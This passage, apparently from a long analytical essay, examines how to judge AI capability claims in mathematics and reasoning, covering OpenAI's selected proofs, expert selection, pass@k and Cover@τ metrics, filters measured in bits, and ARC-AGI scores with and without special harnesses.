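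OpenAI's best-known result is also the least useful for estimating a rate. It is the model's claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians had made little progress on it. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to how much effort it took.

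### Checking the selected proofs

The existence claim for the zeta result is much better supported than any rate claim. The paper is 199 pages long, but OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. A mathematician can therefore focus on whether those nine lines express the intended theorem.

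Of the 372 results, 42% have complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The evidence for the other results is weaker. OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the unformalised results "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). By 10 October, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. All three withdrawn proofs were for results without Lean proofs (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

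Three withdrawals from 722 manuscripts don't establish a low error rate, because mathematicians had had only four days to read them. Reviewing an ordinary proof can take half a year or more, so the number of withdrawals will probably rise. That doesn't make every unchecked proof doubtful, since OpenAI's staff had already chosen which results to publish. Nobody will know how accurately they chose until other people have checked a fair sample.

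The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, had recommended publishing the model, prompts and computation behind a result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave an average for the computation, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. While the model remains private, nobody outside OpenAI can pose the 4,000 problems to it again and measure the rate.

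### The expert and the model as one system

One reply is that mathematicians always read an AI's output, so the expert is part of the deployed system, as a test suite is for a programmer. On this view, the success rate after expert selection is the fair measure.

The reply works well for a mathematician in her own field. She knows the literature, can judge a proof of her own lemma, and will apply the same judgement every time she uses the model. Moskowitz relays an example from Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers, about a colleague who used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, one of which was "really good". This informal description of what the colleague and the AI achieved together is fair because it includes the 99 questions the colleague had to read and reject.

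Her reading time has to count towards the budget, and it can cost far more than the sampling. Thirty referees spent two days in June on 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each, or about half to three-quarters of a day per report. At this pace, one mathematician would need five to eight days to read ten attempts at one problem, while GPT-6 Astra could write them for about $36 at its October cost. She could probably reject some bad proofs quickly, but some correct proofs took hours to decipher, and Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, considered the difficulty of checking the solutions one of the round's main findings.

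An expert with that much time might not need the model. OpenAI said that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the February problems in a week. A high score for experts working with a model therefore doesn't show what the model added, unless similar experts also try the problems without it. This concern is weaker for problems that specialists have failed to solve for years. Picking out a correct proof of such a problem from many attempts takes good judgement, but the model still had to produce the proof.

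Under this reply, the claim about OpenAI's February results describes a system made up of OpenAI researchers, the experts who commented on the proofs, and a model that changed during the week. It is fair to say that this system produced five proofs that are probably correct. However, no customer could assemble the same system, and First Proof had asked what AI could do without an expert.

Many users also lack the expertise to recognize a correct proof. For an engineer who needs a lemma outside her field and can't judge the proof, the success rate of a single answer, or of an automatic system such as ProofCouncil, is more relevant than the rate a specialist achieves by selecting among many samples.

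First Proof's formal rounds measured systems working alone, so they don't give a success rate for experts working with models. A trial could measure that rate by giving the same new problems to two groups of mathematicians, only one of which could use the model, and recording the hours and money each group spent. Separate referees would then grade all the proofs without knowing which group submitted each one.

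## Whether selection shows an ability of the model or of the system

Suppose a machine types characters at random, and a perfect proof checker discards everything that isn't a valid proof of a chosen theorem. Together they will eventually prove any theorem that has a proof, and they will never output an invalid one. The combined system can prove theorems, but the typing machine has no mathematical ability, since it would produce the same kind of text whatever the checker was looking for.

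The checker only checks the proofs it receives, so it can't prove theorems alone either. The ability belongs to the generator and checker together, so a claim that is true of the system may not be true of the generator. Someone who buys the whole system can ignore this distinction, but it matters to someone who plans to use the model with a different filter or none, and to researchers who want to know what the model has learned.

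### A lucky throw

Philosophers have long argued about what a single success shows. In a common example, which goes back to Kenny's *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976), a poor darts player hits the bull once by luck. She can't do it again when asked, so it seems wrong to say that she is able to hit the bull. Yet she did hit it, so in a sense she was able to on that throw. The word "can" covers both what is possible on one occasion and what a person can do at will, and claims about ability usually concern the latter.

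Kenny also points out that a novice may be able to hit a dartboard without being able to hit the top half or the bottom half at will, even though every dart that hits the board lands in one of them. Similarly, if a model gives the right answer once in a thousand samples, a list of 5,000 samples will contain a right answer 99.3% of the time. The model can reliably produce such a list, but it can't reliably produce the right answer, which a selector has to pick from the list.

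The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* separates general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to do so now. A model without its filter may not be like this player, because a filter can make up for missing skill in a way that a racquet can't. A racquet is of little use to someone who has never learned to serve, but a proof checker with unlimited time will find proofs in a random typist's output.

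A better way to find out what the model contributes is to test a generator with no information about the task, such as a random typist, using the same filter and budget. With any realistic budget, the random typist would produce no proofs. If a language model produces some, the difference is due to the model.

### Reliable success when the model tries

The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, which would exclude most machines. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, leave open whether models are agents and adapt an old idea about people, that someone who would do a thing if she tried is able to do it. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

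"Trying" here means only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output. One test is to change the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the + sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right, but it will also output 57 for 24 + 34, so its right answer is a coincidence.

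Harding and Sharadin also imagine a model similar to the typist, called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could in principle produce any text that a language model produces. They conclude that it has very few abilities, because it doesn't succeed reliably and its output doesn't depend on the question. For the same reason, they regard a few cherry-picked successes as weak evidence of what a model can do.

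A model that succeeds once in a thousand samples is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the trained network alone and treat the sampling procedure as a background condition. If the background conditions allow only one sample, the model fails 999 times in a thousand and lacks the capability. If drawing 5,000 samples and filtering them also counts as a background condition, the same model succeeds almost every time and has it.

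Harding and Sharadin also suggest that when the software around a model becomes especially complex, it makes sense to treat the two together as a new model. The capability would then belong to the system. They call the choice of boundary largely conventional, so their account doesn't settle whether a filter is a condition for testing the model or part of a larger system. It does imply that a random typist lacks the ability to prove things, however good the checker is, because random typing isn't directed at proving anything.

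The required reliability also depends on the task. For harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin note that it may be a concern if a model does so in any situation at all, so even one success in a thousand could be enough to count as having the capability.

More recent definitions also require a pattern of success. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as consistent behaviour over groups of similar questions and excludes the result of any single sample. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance to stay significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It also distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which need further training.

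A 1-in-1,000 success rate is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as random guessing. On a multiple-choice question with five options, that rate is far worse than guessing, which succeeds 20% of the time. But suppose a theorem has only one acceptable proof, 100 characters long. Someone typing at random on a 50-key keyboard would have about a 1 in 10^170 chance of producing it in one attempt. A model that produces it once in a thousand attempts is unreliable, but it must have learned a great deal about what such a proof looks like.

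### Pass@k as the boundary of reasoning

The same question arises in a dispute about how reasoning models learn. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly improves these models' single-sample scores, but it could do so either by teaching them new ways to reason or by making them use their existing ones more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing models before and after training. They used pass@k with large values of k, which they say they chose to find the boundary of a model's reasoning, not to assess its practical use.

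The trained models did better than the base models with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

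Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. In a simplified example, a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises its success rate to 60% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 80%. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly *sharpens* a model, concentrating its output on some solutions it could already reach and losing others.

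They also calculated how likely the base model was to write a trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled those the base model tends to produce. This is suggestive, but it rests on 16 solutions to each of two problems. They then tested *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. Distillation raised pass@k at every value of k they plotted, so the measure can detect when a model becomes able to solve more problems.

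*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the boundary matters even if no user draws a thousand samples. Training needs correct solutions to reinforce, so the paper uses pass@k to indicate on which problems training could improve the model. But if training draws only eight samples per problem, it would rarely include a solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts.

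Researchers still use pass@k in this way. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, treat the base model's coverage as an upper limit and propose a training method meant to raise single-sample accuracy without narrowing coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can train a model to solve problems its base model cannot. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually overtake the base model. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

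### What guessing alone achieves

Critics object that a large k rewards guessing. Someone who guesses at random among five options has a pass@16 of 97% (1 − 0.8^16). Every answer on the AIME, the mathematics exam behind the Grok 3 dispute, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even there a program that guessed at random would have a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They point out that a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and that base models overtook trained ones on programming problems too. For mathematics, they read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On the AIME, the base model had done so for five out of six and the trained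 model for four out of six.

Guessing therefore seems to have inflated both models' scores by similar amounts, so it is unlikely to explain the base model's lead. But the AIME check covers very few problems, and a difference of one problem could easily be chance. Yue and colleagues also concede that with an "astronomically large k", even tokens drawn at random would eventually form a correct solution. They argue that base models succeed with 128 or 1,024 samples, which are practical numbers.

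In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) compared real models with a generator whose answers don't depend on the question. They listed the most common answers in the training section of MATH, a set of competition problems, and submitted the first k answers on the list as the generator's k attempts at each new problem. They used the same 128 test problems as Brown and colleagues.

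With 1,000 attempts per problem, the list contained the right answer 73% of the time. The 57% coverage reported earlier for Pythia-160M is lower, even though the model had 10,000 attempts. All the Pythia models that Yona and colleagues examined did worse than the list, including one with 12 billion parameters.

They also read ten solutions in which the 12-billion-parameter model reached the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. One problem asked how far a cyclist had ridden when he met a friend. The model wrote that 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5. The correct answer is 5 miles, but it doesn't follow from that equation. High coverage of this kind isn't evidence of mathematical ability, because a list of common numbers achieves higher coverage.

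Llama-3-70B did show some ability. With 1,000 samples, its coverage was 97%, compared with 73% for the list. But when Yona and colleagues took only ten samples from the model and filled the other 990 attempts from the list, coverage was already 91%, so ten samples were enough for three-quarters of the model's advantage. They suggest that a model either knows the answer or can do little better than make an informed guess.

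The comparison slightly favours the list, since it never repeats an answer and a model often does. The result also depends on the model and the task. When Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers that a smaller Llama model gave to grade-school arithmetic problems, more than 90% had valid reasoning. A blind list would be useless for programs or long proofs, so coverage is better evidence of ability there. For questions with short answers, researchers should publish a guessing baseline beside pass@k.

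### Requiring a share of the samples to be right

Another response to guessing is to stop counting problems that a model solves only rarely. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Cover@τ*, the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of the samples is right. Cover@0.2, for example, counts only problems that the model solves at least 20% of the time. Raising τ shifts the measure from problems the model can sometimes solve to those it solves dependably.

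They also show exactly how the new measure relates to pass@k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

The left side is the problem's pass@k. The right side adds up the weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) of all thresholds τ that the problem meets. Averaging both sides over all problems shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. When k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds near zero. At k = 256, thresholds below 1% carry 92% of the weight, so pass@256 depends mostly on whether a model ever solves a problem and hardly at all on how often it does.

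Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several versions they had trained further. One task asked for probabilities, and its test set contained only 30 different answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, the starting model had a pass@k of 100%. On a harder version of the task, its coverage was higher than the trained models' at thresholds below 1% but fell sharply at 2.5%.

The table gives averages over five tasks from OMEGA, a mathematics dataset. The test problems differed in kind from the practice problems. GRPO and KL-Cov are two of the training methods.

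| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The starting model solved almost no problems dependably, while KL-Cov raised nearly a quarter of them to an 80% success rate. The threshold can also change which training method looks best. On an integration task from another dataset, GRPO scored 66.0% and KL-Cov 62.0% at a threshold of 0.2, but at 0.8 KL-Cov scored 56.3% and GRPO 48.7%.

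Cover@τ removes lucky guesses only if the threshold is well above the rate that guessing achieves. On five-option questions, a blind guesser is right 20% of the time and so meets a threshold of 0.2 on every question. When guessing is hopeless, a high threshold would exclude real successes, such as an open mathematical problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts. It would also exclude most of AlphaCode's successes, since fewer than 1% of its programs passed even the example tests. So a single threshold for every task can't replace a comparison with chance.

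Both sides of the dispute broadly agree that base models solve more problems when very low success rates count, while trained models solve more problems reliably. If ability means having some chance of success, reinforcement learning often reduces it. But if ability means reliable success, as Harding and Sharadin hold, then raising a success rate from 5% to 60% gives the model an ability it lacked, even without a new method. It is still unclear how many of the rare successes come from sound reasoning, and finding out requires reading the solutions.

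### Measuring the filter in bits

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is a standard measure of how far a filter has changed the model's output, whereas success rates show how much the filter helps. It compares the probability that the system produces an output with the probability that the model alone would have produced it. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the outputs that the system returns. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2.

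Suppose a filter always accepts or always rejects a given text, and accepts a share s of the model's samples. If the system keeps sampling until the filter accepts, every acceptable output becomes 1/s times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for every acceptable output, so the shift is −log₂ s bits. Accepting half the samples shifts the output by one bit, and accepting 1%, roughly the share that passed AlphaCode's example tests, shifts it by 6.6 bits.

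Researchers had often used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the shift that best-of-n causes. It uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula gives an upper limit on the shift, although many papers had claimed it was exact. The limit is 4.6 bits for 64 samples and 18.5 bits for a million.

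Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a selector that prefers 1. However many samples the system draws, the selector can at most make 1 certain, which is a shift of one bit. The formula's value, however, keeps growing with the number of samples, n. It is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with long programs or proofs, but can be far too high when only a few answers are possible.

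In the example of the 100-character proof, the typist's chance of success in one attempt is 1 in 50^100, so the checker must supply a shift of about 564 bits. If a language model writes the same proof once in a thousand attempts, the checker must supply only 10. The model contributes the other 554 bits compared with random typing, so most of the improvement comes from the model, even though it is unreliable.

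The number of bits doesn't measure whether the filter improved anything. A filter that kept only texts whose character count was a multiple of 100 would accept about 1% of samples and shift the output by 6.6 bits, but the answers would be no better. The number of bits also doesn't measure practical value. If half of a model's answers are right, a perfect filter leaves only right answers with a shift of one bit, which could turn a useless product into a dependable one.

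The measure is also a poor guide to the knowledge or effort behind a choice. A mathematician who picks the best of ten proofs shifts the output by at most two bits, though the choice may take days of work and years of training. A proof checker can shift it by hundreds of bits by applying fixed rules. The measure also covers only selection among finished samples, so it misses the checks that o3 wrote and ran within a single sample, as well as any hints or feedback that changed what the model wrote.

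### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

An early public argument about whether to credit the model or the system concerned ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported solving about half the puzzles in a public test set with GPT-4o.

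For each puzzle, he had GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 Python programs that might express the rule. His system ran them on the example pairs and used the results to choose which ones to use on the new grid. Every puzzle comes with these examples, and the system did not use the right answer for the new grid to make its selection. The result therefore meets the condition on information and fairly describes what the whole system could do with that many samples.

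GPT-4o must have done most of the narrowing from all possible programs to a correct one. If about one of its programs in 8,000 passes the examples, the filter contributes about 13 bits of selection. Getting even a short working program from random text would take hundreds of bits, and 8,000 random strings would almost certainly contain none. But GPT-4o couldn't tell which of its programs were right without running them, and someone who asked it for a single program would often have received a wrong one.

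Chollet responded that the result fitted an approach he already favoured, in which a language model guides a search through possible programs. He thought it showed the strength of combining a model with a search, but not that the model could reason through such puzzles alone. The calculation in bits is compatible with this reading, since the system needed both GPT-4o's good candidates and the test. Greenblatt also contributed by designing the prompts and having GPT-4o revise promising programs that failed, and the 13 bits include neither the prompt design nor the revisions.

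Whether a score shows the ability of the model or of the system can be disputed even when nobody selects among samples. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made of interactive environments. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features affect what information the model can use as it works, so the 37-point difference doesn't come from choosing the best of many attempts.

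The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, because the harness behind it is the same for every provider. The Next Web's headline went further, attributing OpenAI's 99.9% to "a harness, not the model". On Harding and Sharadin's account, the 99.9% would be evidence of what Astra can do in favourable conditions if the harness is only a background condition. If the harness is complex enough to count as part of a new system, the score would belong to Astra and the harness together. On either reading, someone who uses Astra without the harness's features has no reason to expect 99.9%.
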